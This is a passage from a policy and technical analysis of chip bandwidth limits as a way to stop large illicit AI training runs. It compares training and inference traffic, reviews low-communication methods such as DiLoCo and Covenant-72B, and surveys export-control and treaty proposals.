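|---|---|---|
| Gradients per step | About 406 billion × 2 bytes | 812 GB |
| Training traffic | 812 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds per step | 131 GB/s each way |
| Prompts a set can process | 5,000 tokens/s ÷ 16 GPUs × 128 GPUs | 40,000 tokens/s |
| Inference traffic | 40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits ÷ 8 | 85 KB/s |
| Ratio of training to inference | 131 GB/s ÷ 85 KB/s | About 1.5 million |
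| Low-communication training | 8.12 GB ÷ 620 seconds | 13.1 MB/s each way |
| Illustrative limit | 1 Mb/s ÷ 8 | 125 KB/s each way |

The 6.2 seconds follow from the amount of arithmetic and the speed of the GPUs. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and one step covers 16.8 million tokens. Each GPU performed roughly 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the H100's peak of 989 trillion listed in *Chip Specifications* by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm.

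The inference figure starts from a test in which Meta processed 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 GPUs. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Output is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second, so the prompts determine the bandwidth inference needs.

The ratio of 1.5 million assumes ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart also allow for low-communication methods, based on small-scale experiments, in which sets exchange 100 times less data, 100 times less often. Their limit of 1 Mb/s is about 1.5 times what inference needs and 105 times less than this kind of training needs. They offer the limit as an illustration and don't recommend it for a real treaty.

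At 1 Mb/s, sending 8.12 GB takes 18 hours, while the computation between exchanges takes about ten minutes. The 128 sets would therefore train about 105 times more slowly than without the limit, but still about 1.2 times as fast as one set alone. No limit on outside bandwidth can stop an owner from training on one set, so the limit works if joining more sets gains the owner almost nothing.

### What could pass through a high-bandwidth window?

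Loading the 812 GB model into a set at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days, which is why there is a high-bandwidth window about every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the model loads in 16 seconds.

In the 48 hours between windows, the slow link carries 21.6 GB in each direction. The 16-second window carries 38 times as much. If the window is open in both directions, every set could send out a full copy of its model and receive the average of all the copies. A set would compute nearly 28,000 steps between windows, compared with 100 between exchanges in the low-communication case. It is far from clear that a large model would train well with so few exchanges, but the owner would not need to compress anything.

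Opening the window only for incoming data would suit honest users, who mostly need to load models. Outgoing data would then have to use the slow link, which would make exchanging gradients harder but not rule it out. To send 812 GB of gradients in 48 hours, an owner would have to compress them 38-fold, and Scher and Thiergart already allow for 100-fold compression.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) suggests a stricter procedure. The owner first loads the model onto a server that the verifier trusts, which checks that the file is permitted and then passes it to the set. The paper also considers exempting infrequent bursts, but an occasional exchange of gradients would look like such a burst.

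A window should be limited in bytes as well as in seconds. An institute at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained its K2-Horizon family of open models on servers with eight GPUs and a 400 Gb/s network link for each GPU (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Sixteen such servers make a set of 128 GPUs, which could together receive 6.4 TB per second. If the window opened every link, the set could receive almost eight copies of Llama 3.1 405B in one second.

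### The check on pipeline parallelism

An owner might avoid exchanging gradients between copies of a model by spreading one copy over all the sets. Scher and Thiergart imagine 128 sets, each holding successive layers of a very deep model. To make the owner's task easier, they assume that each token's activations are only 5,000 numbers, far fewer than Llama's 16,384. At two bytes per number, that is 10 KB per token, so a 125 KB/s link can carry the activations for 12.5 tokens per second.

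Even with 100-fold compression, the sets would process only 1,250 tokens per second. Scher and Thiergart compare this with Llama's 2.6 million tokens per second and conclude that training would be about 2,000 times slower. This overstates the slowdown if the model really is 128 times deeper, because each token then needs about 128 times as much computation. Unrestricted chips would process only about 20,000 tokens per second, so the limit would slow training about 16-fold. Even so, 1,250 tokens per second is far too slow for a large training run, since ten trillion tokens would take about 250 years.

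Pipeline parallelism deserves more attention as models grow, because the list of activations grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Sparser designs might compress the list further.

Scher and Thiergart consider the inference estimate a major source of error. It extrapolates from 16 GPUs to 128, but a larger group may process more tokens per GPU. Few companies publish figures for large inference clusters. Developers also keep finding ways to serve models faster, such as storing parameters with fewer bits. If an operator needs more tokens per second than the limit allows, the proposed remedy is a smaller set.

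### The same calculation for a 2026 model

Llama uses all its parameters for every token, but most large models now consist largely of experts, and each token uses only some of them. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that this lets total parameters grow much faster than the computation per token. Training then produces more gradients for the same amount of arithmetic, which should widen the gap between training and inference.

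The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for A.X K2, a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom. The model has 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token. SK Telecom trained it on 8.2 trillion tokens, using 512 NVIDIA B200s for about 70 days. Each step covered 16,384 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 67 million tokens, which at that rate took about 50 seconds. At two bytes per gradient, each set would have to exchange 1,376 GB in that time, or 28 GB/s each way. Two bytes is realistic, because *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding gradients to 16 bits before exchanging them.

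This is about a fifth of Llama's 131 GB/s, because 512 chips take much longer per step than 16,384 do. If SK Telecom had used 16,384 B200s at the same efficiency, a step would have taken about 1.5 seconds and each set would have needed 890 GB/s. The traffic a limit has to block therefore depends on the size of the whole cluster as well as the model.

Inference has sped up even more. For DeepSeek-R1, a model of similar size, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate up to about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, a set of 128 would need 2.6 MB/s, about 30 times the figure for Llama. Their example, with 72 GPUs, needs 1.4 MB/s, slightly more than the 1 MB/s limit they propose. With 16,384 chips in both cases, the ratio of training to inference traffic falls from 1.5 million for Llama to about 350,000 for A.X K2. The mixture-of-experts design raises the ratio, but faster inference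 lowers it by more. With only 512 chips, the ratio is about 11,000.

For a cluster of 512 chips, the allowance for low-communication training reduces the 28 GB/s to 2.8 MB/s, almost the same as the 2.6 MB/s for busy inference.

But 512 chips make up only four sets. If four sets need 2.8 MB/s each to train at full speed, then at 0.7 MB/s they train no faster than one set alone. Adding more sets doesn't help, because the link limits the number of exchanges per day, so the extra chips would only sit idle for longer. The table applies this reasoning to a model like A.X K2, using sets of 128 B200s and the full low-communication allowance.

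| Outside bandwidth | Fastest possible training with any number of sets |
|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s (Scher and Thiergart) | Slower than one set alone |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | As fast as 1.4 unrestricted sets |
| 2.6 MB/s (busy inference) | As fast as 3.7 unrestricted sets |
| 1 GB/s (the Bureau of Industry and Security's example) | As fast as about 1,400 unrestricted sets |

A company with 10,000 chips and a limit of 2.6 MB/s could therefore train about as fast as with 470 unrestricted chips, so the limit would still be severe. The Bureau's 1 GB/s limit would barely restrict the company. Without the allowance, 1 GB/s would make joining sets slower than using one alone, so that limit is reasonable only if low-communication training fails for large models. All these figures also apply only if the developer keeps the same batch size, which is the amount of text in each step. A larger batch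 makes exchanges less frequent. DeepSeek used up to 94.4 million tokens per step for its largest V4 model, 1.4 times as many as SK Telecom.

The inference rate per GPU depends on how fast a service the operator sells. In an example from SemiAnalysis, a GPU produces about 5,900 tokens per second in total when each user receives 25 per second, but only 200 when each user receives 260. At two bytes per token, the 1 Mb/s limit allows about 490 tokens per second per GPU. A fast, expensive service would fit within the limit, while a cheap bulk service would lose more than 90% of its output. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could shrink text to less than one bit per token. At exactly one bit, even 10,000 tokens per second per GPU would need only 1.28 Mb/s for the whole set.

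Average traffic may also be far below these peaks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates from Google's published token totals that about 100 H100s' worth of computing power receives 20 KB/s of text. That is an average over all of Google's chips, some of which do other work, so a limit set at that rate would slow the busiest chips.

### Cached context and long prompts

A model caches its intermediate results for a prompt to avoid computing them again for each word of the answer. Services like DeepSeek's, which process prompts and generate answers on separate chips, have to move this cache from one group of chips to the other.

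*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports measurements of this traffic for several models. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, eight H200s produced between 2.6 and 60 Gb/s of cached data. At those rates, a set of 128 that only processed prompts for another set would send between 5 and 120 GB/s. The upper figure is close to the 131 GB/s of gradients in the Llama calculation, so a limit could not permit one and forbid the other.

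The gap reopens if each set handles both parts of the job, because then only text crosses the boundary. But the Moonshot and Tsinghua researchers wanted to run the two parts on different chips in different clusters, which raised throughput by about 15% for the same money in their case study. An operator under the limit would have to give up that gain or put both kinds of chip in one set.

Newer models cache much less, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. At 32,000 tokens, one recent design produced one-thirteenth as much data per second as an older type. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the most efficient model needed 1.5 Gb/s for eight chips, still nearly 1,500 times 1 Mb/s.

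Even long prompts need little bandwidth. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens, which come to about 2 MB and would take 16 seconds to arrive at 1 Mb/s if nobody else were using the link. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the cached results for such a prompt take up a tenth as much space as in an earlier DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek keeps them on disk to reuse when another request begins with the same text. The gap hardly changes if the disks are inside the set, but it narrows sharply if they are outside, because cached data then crosses the boundary. Reuse also lets a set accept more prompts for the same computation, which increases the permitted traffic somewhat.

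Large models also need many chips to run well. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit in the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s, and NVIDIA describes configurations for serving DeepSeek-V4 on more than 100 GPUs. A set of 128 chips would be large enough for some of these deployments, but not for DeepSeek's earlier one, which used 176 chips.

### Images and video

Pictures contain far more data than text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin generated one 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image every two seconds and measured peak traffic of about 700 KB/s. They conclude that image generation stays below their 1 MB/s limit, but their cluster had only four A100s. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a set of 128 would peak at about 22 MB/s, more than the 13.1 MB/s of low-communication training in the Llama case.

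So images narrow the gap, though probably by less than this suggests. The measured traffic comes to 1.4 MB per image, and ordinary image compression would reduce that considerably. A separate limit for each direction would help more, because an image generator receives short descriptions and sends out large files, while a set in a shared training run must also receive large files. A regulator could allow 22 MB/s outward and keep the inward limit near the rate for text.

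Video generation was easier. When the researchers generated clips of about five seconds, the pauses between bursts were longer and total traffic was lower, because each clip takes so much computation. Models that analyse video would instead take in large files and send out short answers, so the limit to keep tight would be the outward one.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Reinforcement learning poses a more basic problem. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference and often takes most of the computing power. The attempts leave a set as text, as answers to customers do, so a bandwidth limit can't block the attempts without also blocking the answers.

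Sets that produce attempts need new copies of the model as it improves, and the limit does slow their delivery. The largest K2-Horizon model takes up 758 GB, so sending one new copy at 1 Mb/s would take 70 days.

Developers now also divide this training in a way that needs little communication. According to *K2-Horizon*, the team trained five separate versions of its largest model, each for a different kind of task such as search or scientific reasoning, and merged them within a few minutes. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 of the 13.3 days that followed the main training. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for V4 before combining their skills in one model. If a specialist's training fits in one set, nothing large has to cross the set's boundary until that training is finished. Moving the finished specialist out would then take 70 days at 1 Mb/s, but 15 seconds through an outward window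 at 400 Gb/s. This is another reason to open windows inward only.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their limit may not be effective against reinforcement learning, or against methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters. The shift toward such training has narrowed the gap between forbidden and permitted work more than any other change since 2024, because much of the forbidden work now produces the same traffic as the permitted work.

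Scher and Thiergart foresaw a related shift, in which developers spend most of their computing power on generating training text. The K2-Horizon team used about ten trillion tokens of synthetic text, or 20 TB at two bytes per token. A company with 79 sets could send it all out in about 23 days under the 1 Mb/s limit. The limit would then apply only to the final training run.

### What one set could train alone

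Outside bandwidth doesn't affect a run that fits inside one set, so the size of the set has to limit such runs. The table scales the A.X K2 run to a single set of 128 B200s, assuming training time is proportional to active parameters times tokens. It covers only the main training, and real efficiency would vary by model.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Time on one set of 128 B200s |
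|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5 trillion | 5 days |
| K2-Horizon 36B | 4.7 billion | 22 trillion | 3.5 months |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 9 months |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 24 billion | 15 trillion | 1 year |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 4.6 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 16 trillion | 18 years |

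A set of 128 is therefore a serious obstacle to training a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek placed about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. It is a much smaller obstacle to training A.X K2, which SK Telecom describes as competitive with strong open models. With the Bureau's 256 accelerators, the A.X K2 run would take about 140 days.

Memory is a second constraint. At 14 bytes per parameter, the training state of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up about 22 TB, while 128 H100s hold only 10 TB. An owner could move some of it to the host processors' memory, but training would be slower. The training state of A.X K2 would just fit on the 128 H100s, which would train the model in about a year at the speed Meta achieved with Llama.

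Better model designs weaken any limit on the number of chips. The two middle-sized K2-Horizon models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens and perform about equally well on many tests, but the 36B version, which uses a mixture-of-experts design, would need only about a seventh of the other's training time. Newer chips have a similar effect, and only an adjustable set could be made smaller in response.

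Shrinking the set soon interferes with inference, though. A set of 72 B200s would take about 16 months to finish the A.X K2 run, but it would be too small for some existing services, which use more than 100 GPUs. A set of 176 would be large enough for DeepSeek's earlier service, but it would finish the same run in less than seven months.

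## Can training methods that need little communication get round the limit?

The 1 Mb/s limit already accounts for training methods that cut traffic 10,000-fold. Scher and Thiergart got that figure in 2024 by multiplying two results from small experiments, one on exchanging data less often and one on sending less data each time. Several teams have since trained much larger models over slow links, so we can now check how much of the saving is real.

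*The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, puts fast data-centre networks at over 400 Gb/s and the links used for decentralised training at under 10 Gb/s. Links that are slow by data-centre standards can still be far faster than 1 Mb/s, since 10 Gb/s is 10,000 times that speed.

### Training alone for many steps

Ordinary data parallelism, which exchanges data at every training step, is impractical over slow links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over 60 Mb/s home connections would take about 5,000 years.

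Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, let the groups work alone for most of the time:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each group trains alone for, say, 500 steps, using its fast internal links as usual.
3. It works out how far each parameter has moved since the start of the round and sends these changes to the others or to a server.
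4. The changes are averaged and applied to the shared copy, from which every group starts the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and four groups finish the round with 1.10, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.30. The average change is 0.20, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.20. DiLoCo adds momentum, so the parameter moves further if earlier rounds pushed it in the same direction. Plain averaging performed poorly in the team's tests.

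The copies can drift apart while the groups train on different text, and averaging copies that have drifted too far loses some of what each has learned. With eight groups, 150 million parameters and 500 steps between exchanges, the drift did no visible harm. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation. Lengthening the gap between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

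Adding groups helped less. Increasing the number from 8 to 64 took eight times as much computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

OpenDiLoCo, a 2024 follow-up, trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Scher and Thiergart report that the model did slightly worse than with ordinary training when groups exchanged data every 125 steps, and worse still when the interval was 500 steps. They therefore assumed that groups could exchange data 100 times less often, rather than 500 times.

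### Sending less at each exchange

The other saving comes from compressing each exchange. A group can round its numbers to fewer bits or send only the largest changes. CocktailSGD, a method that combines both techniques with random selection, compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result. However, its developers tested it on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually on a small amount of specialised data. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multiplying CocktailSGD's saving by DiLoCo's is imprecise.

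*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on combining less frequent communication with compression. Each group trained alone for 30 steps, then divided its changes into blocks of 4,096, picked the 64 largest in each block and rounded them to two bits. It saved what it left out and added it to the next round's changes, a technique called error feedback.

Sending one value in 64 and rounding it from 16 bits to two reduces communication about 73-fold. The saving would be 512-fold (64 times eight) if each two-bit value didn't also need a 12-bit address to show where in the block it belongs. (Lidin and colleagues give a saving of more than 146-fold, which corresponds to 32-bit gradients.) A perfect code for the addresses would need about 7.4 bits per value, which would raise the saving to 109-fold, but the team found that approaching this took too much extra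 work.

Long rounds also make heavy compression riskier. If the parameters were updated in turn, each would wait 64 rounds between updates. That is 1,920 steps with 30-step rounds, but 32,000 with 500-step rounds. The saved changes also shrink by 5% per round, so less than 4% of a change would remain after 64 rounds. In practice large changes are sent first, which reduces the problem, but 500-step rounds and 73-fold compression are unlikely to combine without loss.

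Rounding has a fairly sharp limit. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, tests rounding on a model with two billion parameters. Rounding the exchanged changes to four bits raised the model's error by 0.09%, but rounding to two bits raised it by 32% and to one bit by 83%. Lidin and colleagues managed with two bits, probably because error feedback carried the rounding errors into later rounds.

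Covenant-72B's total saving is about 2,200-fold (30 × 73). This is the largest combined saving in any big training run that has been described in detail, and it is about 22% of the 10,000-fold allowance.

### Larger models and real networks

The table compares the original DiLoCo with three later efforts. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on computers in many places. Covenant AI organised the training of Covenant-72B, which anyone with suitable hardware could join over the internet. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, Google's researchers simulated the hardware failures of a much larger cluster than the one they used.

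| Run | Parameters | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Communication | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 150 million | 8 | 500 | 500 times fewer exchanges | Slightly better than ordinary training |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 100 | 8-bit changes; about 8 minutes per exchange | No matched comparison |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | Up to 9 billion | 8 | 24 | About 100 times less bandwidth | About equal to ordinary training |
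| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | 110 Mb/s out, 500 Mb/s in | No matched comparison |

Streaming DiLoCo came in January 2025, between INTELLECT-1 and Decoupled DiLoCo. It divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn while training continues, so the link carries a steady flow instead of occasional bursts. According to Epoch AI, this and four-bit rounding together reduced the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

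In Decoupled DiLoCo, the groups no longer wait for one another. Ordinary processors do the averaging and carry on if a group is late or missing. Google's main aim was to stop one broken chip from halting a huge cluster, but the change would also help someone evading a limit. If a licence lapsed in one set, the other sets could keep training. Inspectors would lose a clue, because activity in the sets would no longer have to rise and fall together.

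The Google team found little difference in quality with eight groups, and slightly worse results with 16. Google DeepMind (2026) then used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. These speeds are below the Bureau of Industry and Security's example of 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s).

Covenant-72B is much larger and performed about as well as older models of similar size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Meta trained its model on nearly twice as much text, and the two models differ in other ways, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of slow links. Slow-link training can also produce a poor model. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet with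 a different method, scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%.

Sources disagree on whether Covenant-72B is the largest such run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, names it as the largest known model trained on decentralised infrastructure. But 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters with China Mobile in July 2025. The company reports using 1 Gb/s links and communicating 357 times more efficiently than standard methods.

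The number of parameters matters less than the amount of computation. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took less than a third as much computation as A.X K2 and about one-eightieth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Its 20 groups had at least eight B200s each, or about 160 in all. A single set of 128 B200s could do the same training in about 12 weeks at SK Telecom's efficiency, without sending any gradients outside the set. INTELLECT-1's 112 H100s would also have fitted in one set. These runs show that training over slow links works, but neither was much larger than a run the limit would permit anyway.

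### What a set of 128 chips would need

Results from small groups of chips overstate how well slow links would work for large sets. A group of eight chips takes 16 times as long to do a step as a set of 128, so it has 16 times as long to send the results. Covenant-72B's groups trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, but a set of 128 B200s would do the same work in 75 seconds.

Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds for each exchange, which seems too short for their stated link speeds of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. After 73-fold compression, each group would have about 2 GB to send, which would take 143 seconds at 110 Mb/s. Downloading the changes from up to 19 other groups would take about ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. Some of the transfers may have overlapped with training, or the links may have been faster than stated. Even with the longer times, the chips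 would have been training for about 60% of the run.

A fairer test applies each method to the Llama 3.1 405B example, with 128 sets of 128 H100s and 6.2 seconds per step. The next table assumes that a server averages the changes and returns a result as small as each set's contribution, and that sets keep computing during the exchange. It also generously assumes that every method works as well at this scale as in its own test.

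| Method | Outside bandwidth for full speed | Speed at 1 Mb/s | Speed at 100 Mb/s | Speed at 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit changes | 10.9 Gb/s | Less than one set | 1.2 sets | 12 sets |
| INTELLECT-1 | 5.2 Gb/s | Less than one set | 2.4 sets | 24 sets |
| DiLoCo with 500 steps and 16-bit changes | 2.1 Gb/s | Less than one set | 6 sets | 61 sets |
| Covenant-72B | 480 Mb/s | Less than one set | 27 sets | All 128 sets |
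| Scher and Thiergart's allowance | 105 Mb/s | 1.2 sets | 122 sets | All 128 sets |

In this example, none of the demonstrated methods gets round a limit of 1 Mb/s, because training across several sets would be slower than training on one. With a limit of 100 Mb/s, the owner could train at about a fifth of the cluster's speed if Covenant-72B's method worked at this scale. A limit of 1 Gb/s would not slow that method. At the Bureau's 1 GB/s, even INTELLECT-1's fairly simple method would run at full speed.

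An owner could respond to a tight limit by exchanging data even less often. With Covenant-72B's compression, Llama's changes would come to about 11 GB. Sending them at 1 Mb/s would take 25 hours, during which each set could complete about 14,300 steps. This is seven times the longest round Douillard and colleagues tried, and they used a tiny model without compression. At 100 Mb/s, the sets would need to work alone for only about 143 steps, well within the range that has worked in small experiments. A limit of 100 Mb/s would therefore probably not stay effective for long.

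The table also leaves out the loss from dividing the work among many groups. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) examines how DiLoCo's results change with the size of the model and the number of groups. Epoch AI estimates from its results that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase causes the same proportional loss, 128 sets would do the useful work of about 50. Google's more recent results with eight groups suggest a smaller loss, but INTELLECT-1, Decoupled DiLoCo and Covenant-72B all combined 20 groups or fewer. A company with 79 sets would need to combine more groups than anyone has demonstrated with a large model.

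*SPICE* (November 2026) describes a way to train without a central server. Each group sends a selection of its parameter values, rather than the changes to them, to a few partners, which can differ from round to round. Any bandwidth saving has to come from the compression rather than from having fewer partners. With 16 groups, an uncompressed exchange with two partners sends two values per parameter, slightly more than the 1.875 that a ring sends.

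### Splitting the model over slow links

The methods above give every group a full copy of the model. Pipeline parallelism instead splits the model between groups, which send each other activations. As models grow, the activations grow more slowly than the computation. Doubling a layer's width doubles the activations but roughly quadruples the arithmetic. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes this advantage and describes a public run over the internet with a 7.5-billion-parameter model.

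According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis has compressed activations up to 100-fold in this kind of training and used the technique for an eight-billion-parameter model. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports another Pluralis run in June, for a model of the same size, on thousands of GPUs ranging from high-end machines to gaming hardware.

In Scher and Thiergart's example of a very deep model, a limit of 1 Mb/s allows only 1,250 tokens per second, even with 100-fold compression of activations. A limit of 100 Mb/s would allow 125,000, about six times as many as the chips could process, and any limit above about 16 Mb/s would not slow the run. It is unknown whether activations in a model that large would tolerate this much compression, because the evidence comes from models hundreds of times smaller.

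Reinforcement learning has also been done over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to produce attempts at tasks for a model with 32 billion parameters. The nodes did about four times as much computation as the chips that adjusted the model. In this kind of training, nodes can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, which gives new copies time to arrive. At two bytes per parameter, a new copy would take six days to reach a set at 1 Mb/s, but 85 minutes at 100 Mb/s. The tighter limit would still hinder this kind of training, although it wouldn't stop the nodes from producing attempts.

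### Do these methods make the limits obsolete?

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle prevents decentralised training. Fair Observer goes further, claiming that every major objection has been overcome. Pluralis is developing the technology and the Fair Observer article is an advocate's opinion piece, but the progress they cite is real. Published runs grew from 150 million to 72 billion parameters in less than two and a half years. Large companies have other reasons to improve these methods, such as coping with broken chips and using several power supplies, so the research would continue even if nobody wanted to evade a limit.

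Some of the evidence for this view, though, concerns distance rather than bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. NVIDIA has validated training across data centres with a 340-billion-parameter model, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A company that can lay its own fibre between sites does not face anything like a 1 Mb/s limit.

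On the other side, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* stresses how often chips have to synchronise. Epoch AI's longer analysis concludes that bandwidth probably won't prevent frontier-scale training over the internet, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. In December 2025, the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier runs. The computation used was growing about 20-fold a year for decentralised training and about fivefold for frontier training, so catching up would take more than five years even if both trends continued.

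This offers little reassurance to a regulator who relies on restricted sets. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) discusses large companies that train across several data centres and communities that train over the internet. A company with 10,000 chips in restricted sets differs from both because it has plenty of chips, all of the same kind and perhaps in one building, separated only by the limit. Epoch AI's optimism about bandwidth applies to this company, at least if the limit is similar to home internet speeds, but Epoch AI's main reason for doubting decentralised projects does not.

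Scher and Thiergart reply that better training methods are unlikely to completely close the gap between gradients and tokens. Results since 2024 support this for large clusters. If Covenant-72B's 2,200-fold saving carried over, training Llama on 128 sets would still need about 700 times as much outside bandwidth as they estimated for inference. For A.X K2, with the much faster inference of 2026, the ratio would be about 160 on 16,384 chips, but only about five on the 512 chips that SK Telecom actually used.

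The gap therefore gives the most protection against the most important runs. Where a limit has to be looser, it can still shrink an illicit run, even if it doesn't stop it. Under a limit of 2.6 MB/s, which is enough for busy inference, 128 Llama sets using Covenant-72B's method would train about as fast as six sets, or about as fast as 25 with the full 10,000-fold saving. The owner would have to train a much smaller model or wait much longer.

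If training methods improve, the issuer of an adjustable set can lower the limit in the next licence. Scher and Thiergart expect that limits may need to change over time. But the issuer has to learn about the improvement first, and it may not if a state develops the method in secret. The limit also can't fall below what honest users need for inference. A limit that starts at 1 Mb/s can barely be lowered, because the Llama example already needs about 0.7 Mb/s. The issuer could start at 100 Mb/s to leave more room, but owners would then have a better chance to train before it reacts.

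A fixed set does not offer this choice. The Bureau gave its example of 1 GB/s in October 2023, and Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo the following month. If a manufacturer had built that limit into fixed sets at the time, many of those chips would still be running today, and the Llama calculation suggests that owners could train across the sets at full speed with 100-step rounds and 8-bit changes. The manufacturer could have prevented this only by choosing a far lower limit, which would have restricted honest buyers for the life of the chips.

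## Who has proposed or opposed such limits, and what would they cost?

No chipmaker has built the product that the Bureau of Industry and Security gave as an example in 2023, so both designs remain proposals. Some supporters want the United States to be able to sell powerful chips to buyers it only partly trusts. Others want rival governments to be able to check that neither side is training a forbidden model.

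### Selling to partly trusted buyers

A CNAS working paper suggests that chips with limited links could be sold to "semitrusted" buyers for civilian work, which might keep blanket restrictions from spreading to countries like Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The Commerce Department would define a set of security features, and chips with those features would be exempt from new restrictions. CNAS would start with location checks, which chipmakers can introduce soon, and add licences and bandwidth limits later.

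Burga, who co-wrote that paper, turns the idea into a draft rule in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. At the time, a company in a partly restricted country could receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a US export licence. Burga would cut this to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keep the limit of 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. The allowance came from a January 2025 rule that the Commerce Department said four months later it would rescind, but any other cap could be set higher for certified chips in the same way.

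With sets of 128, a buyer would choose between 200 ordinary chips and 13 sets containing 1,664 chips. The difference matters most if the buyer is a smuggler. Burga notes that a shell company costs as little as a few thousand dollars to set up. Ten shell companies could buy 2,000 ordinary chips and join them in one cluster, but if they bought 16,640 restricted chips, their largest cluster would still have only 128 chips.

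Burga's draft might not lead anyone to build sets, though. A chip would qualify for the certificate if it resisted tampering and either allowed location checks or became much less useful for activities such as training dual-use models. Location checks would count after 60 days, and bandwidth limits only after ten months. A chipmaker that could get the certificate with location checks, which are easier to develop, would have little reason to work on bandwidth limits.

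Burga would not sell such chips to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat any of these mechanisms. He also opposes requiring the more difficult mechanisms on all exported chips, since chipmakers might have to adopt them before they are commercially viable. He prefers an incentive and cites a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from ordinary export restrictions if the exporter encrypted it well enough. Large US cloud companies now offer services that meet this standard.

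### Checking an international agreement

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Five include limits on bandwidth or on latency, the delay on a link. Four include kill switches, and three include offline licensing, in which a chip needs a current digital licence to run. On-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations each appear in seven.

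Support for bandwidth limits is narrower than one would expect from five proposals, because Scher is an author of two of them and the category could cover slow cables in a data centre as well as rules inside a chip.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect their guarantee processor to offer its most distinctive advantages in international governance. One reason is that it can support claims about what a chip will do as well as what it has done. For example, a camera can show an inspector how a cluster is connected today, but a fixed-set or adjustable-set limit that nobody can defeat also rules out a larger cluster next month.

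Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be sufficient for governments to gather all AI chips into monitored buildings and for operators to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors can't establish. Such an agreement doesn't need fixed-set or adjustable-set limits, but they could let chips that would otherwise sit idle continue permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be more willing to sign if verification methods allow permitted work to continue.

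### What a smuggler would still have

CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A set limit, offline licensing and location checks would each have affected this scheme differently.

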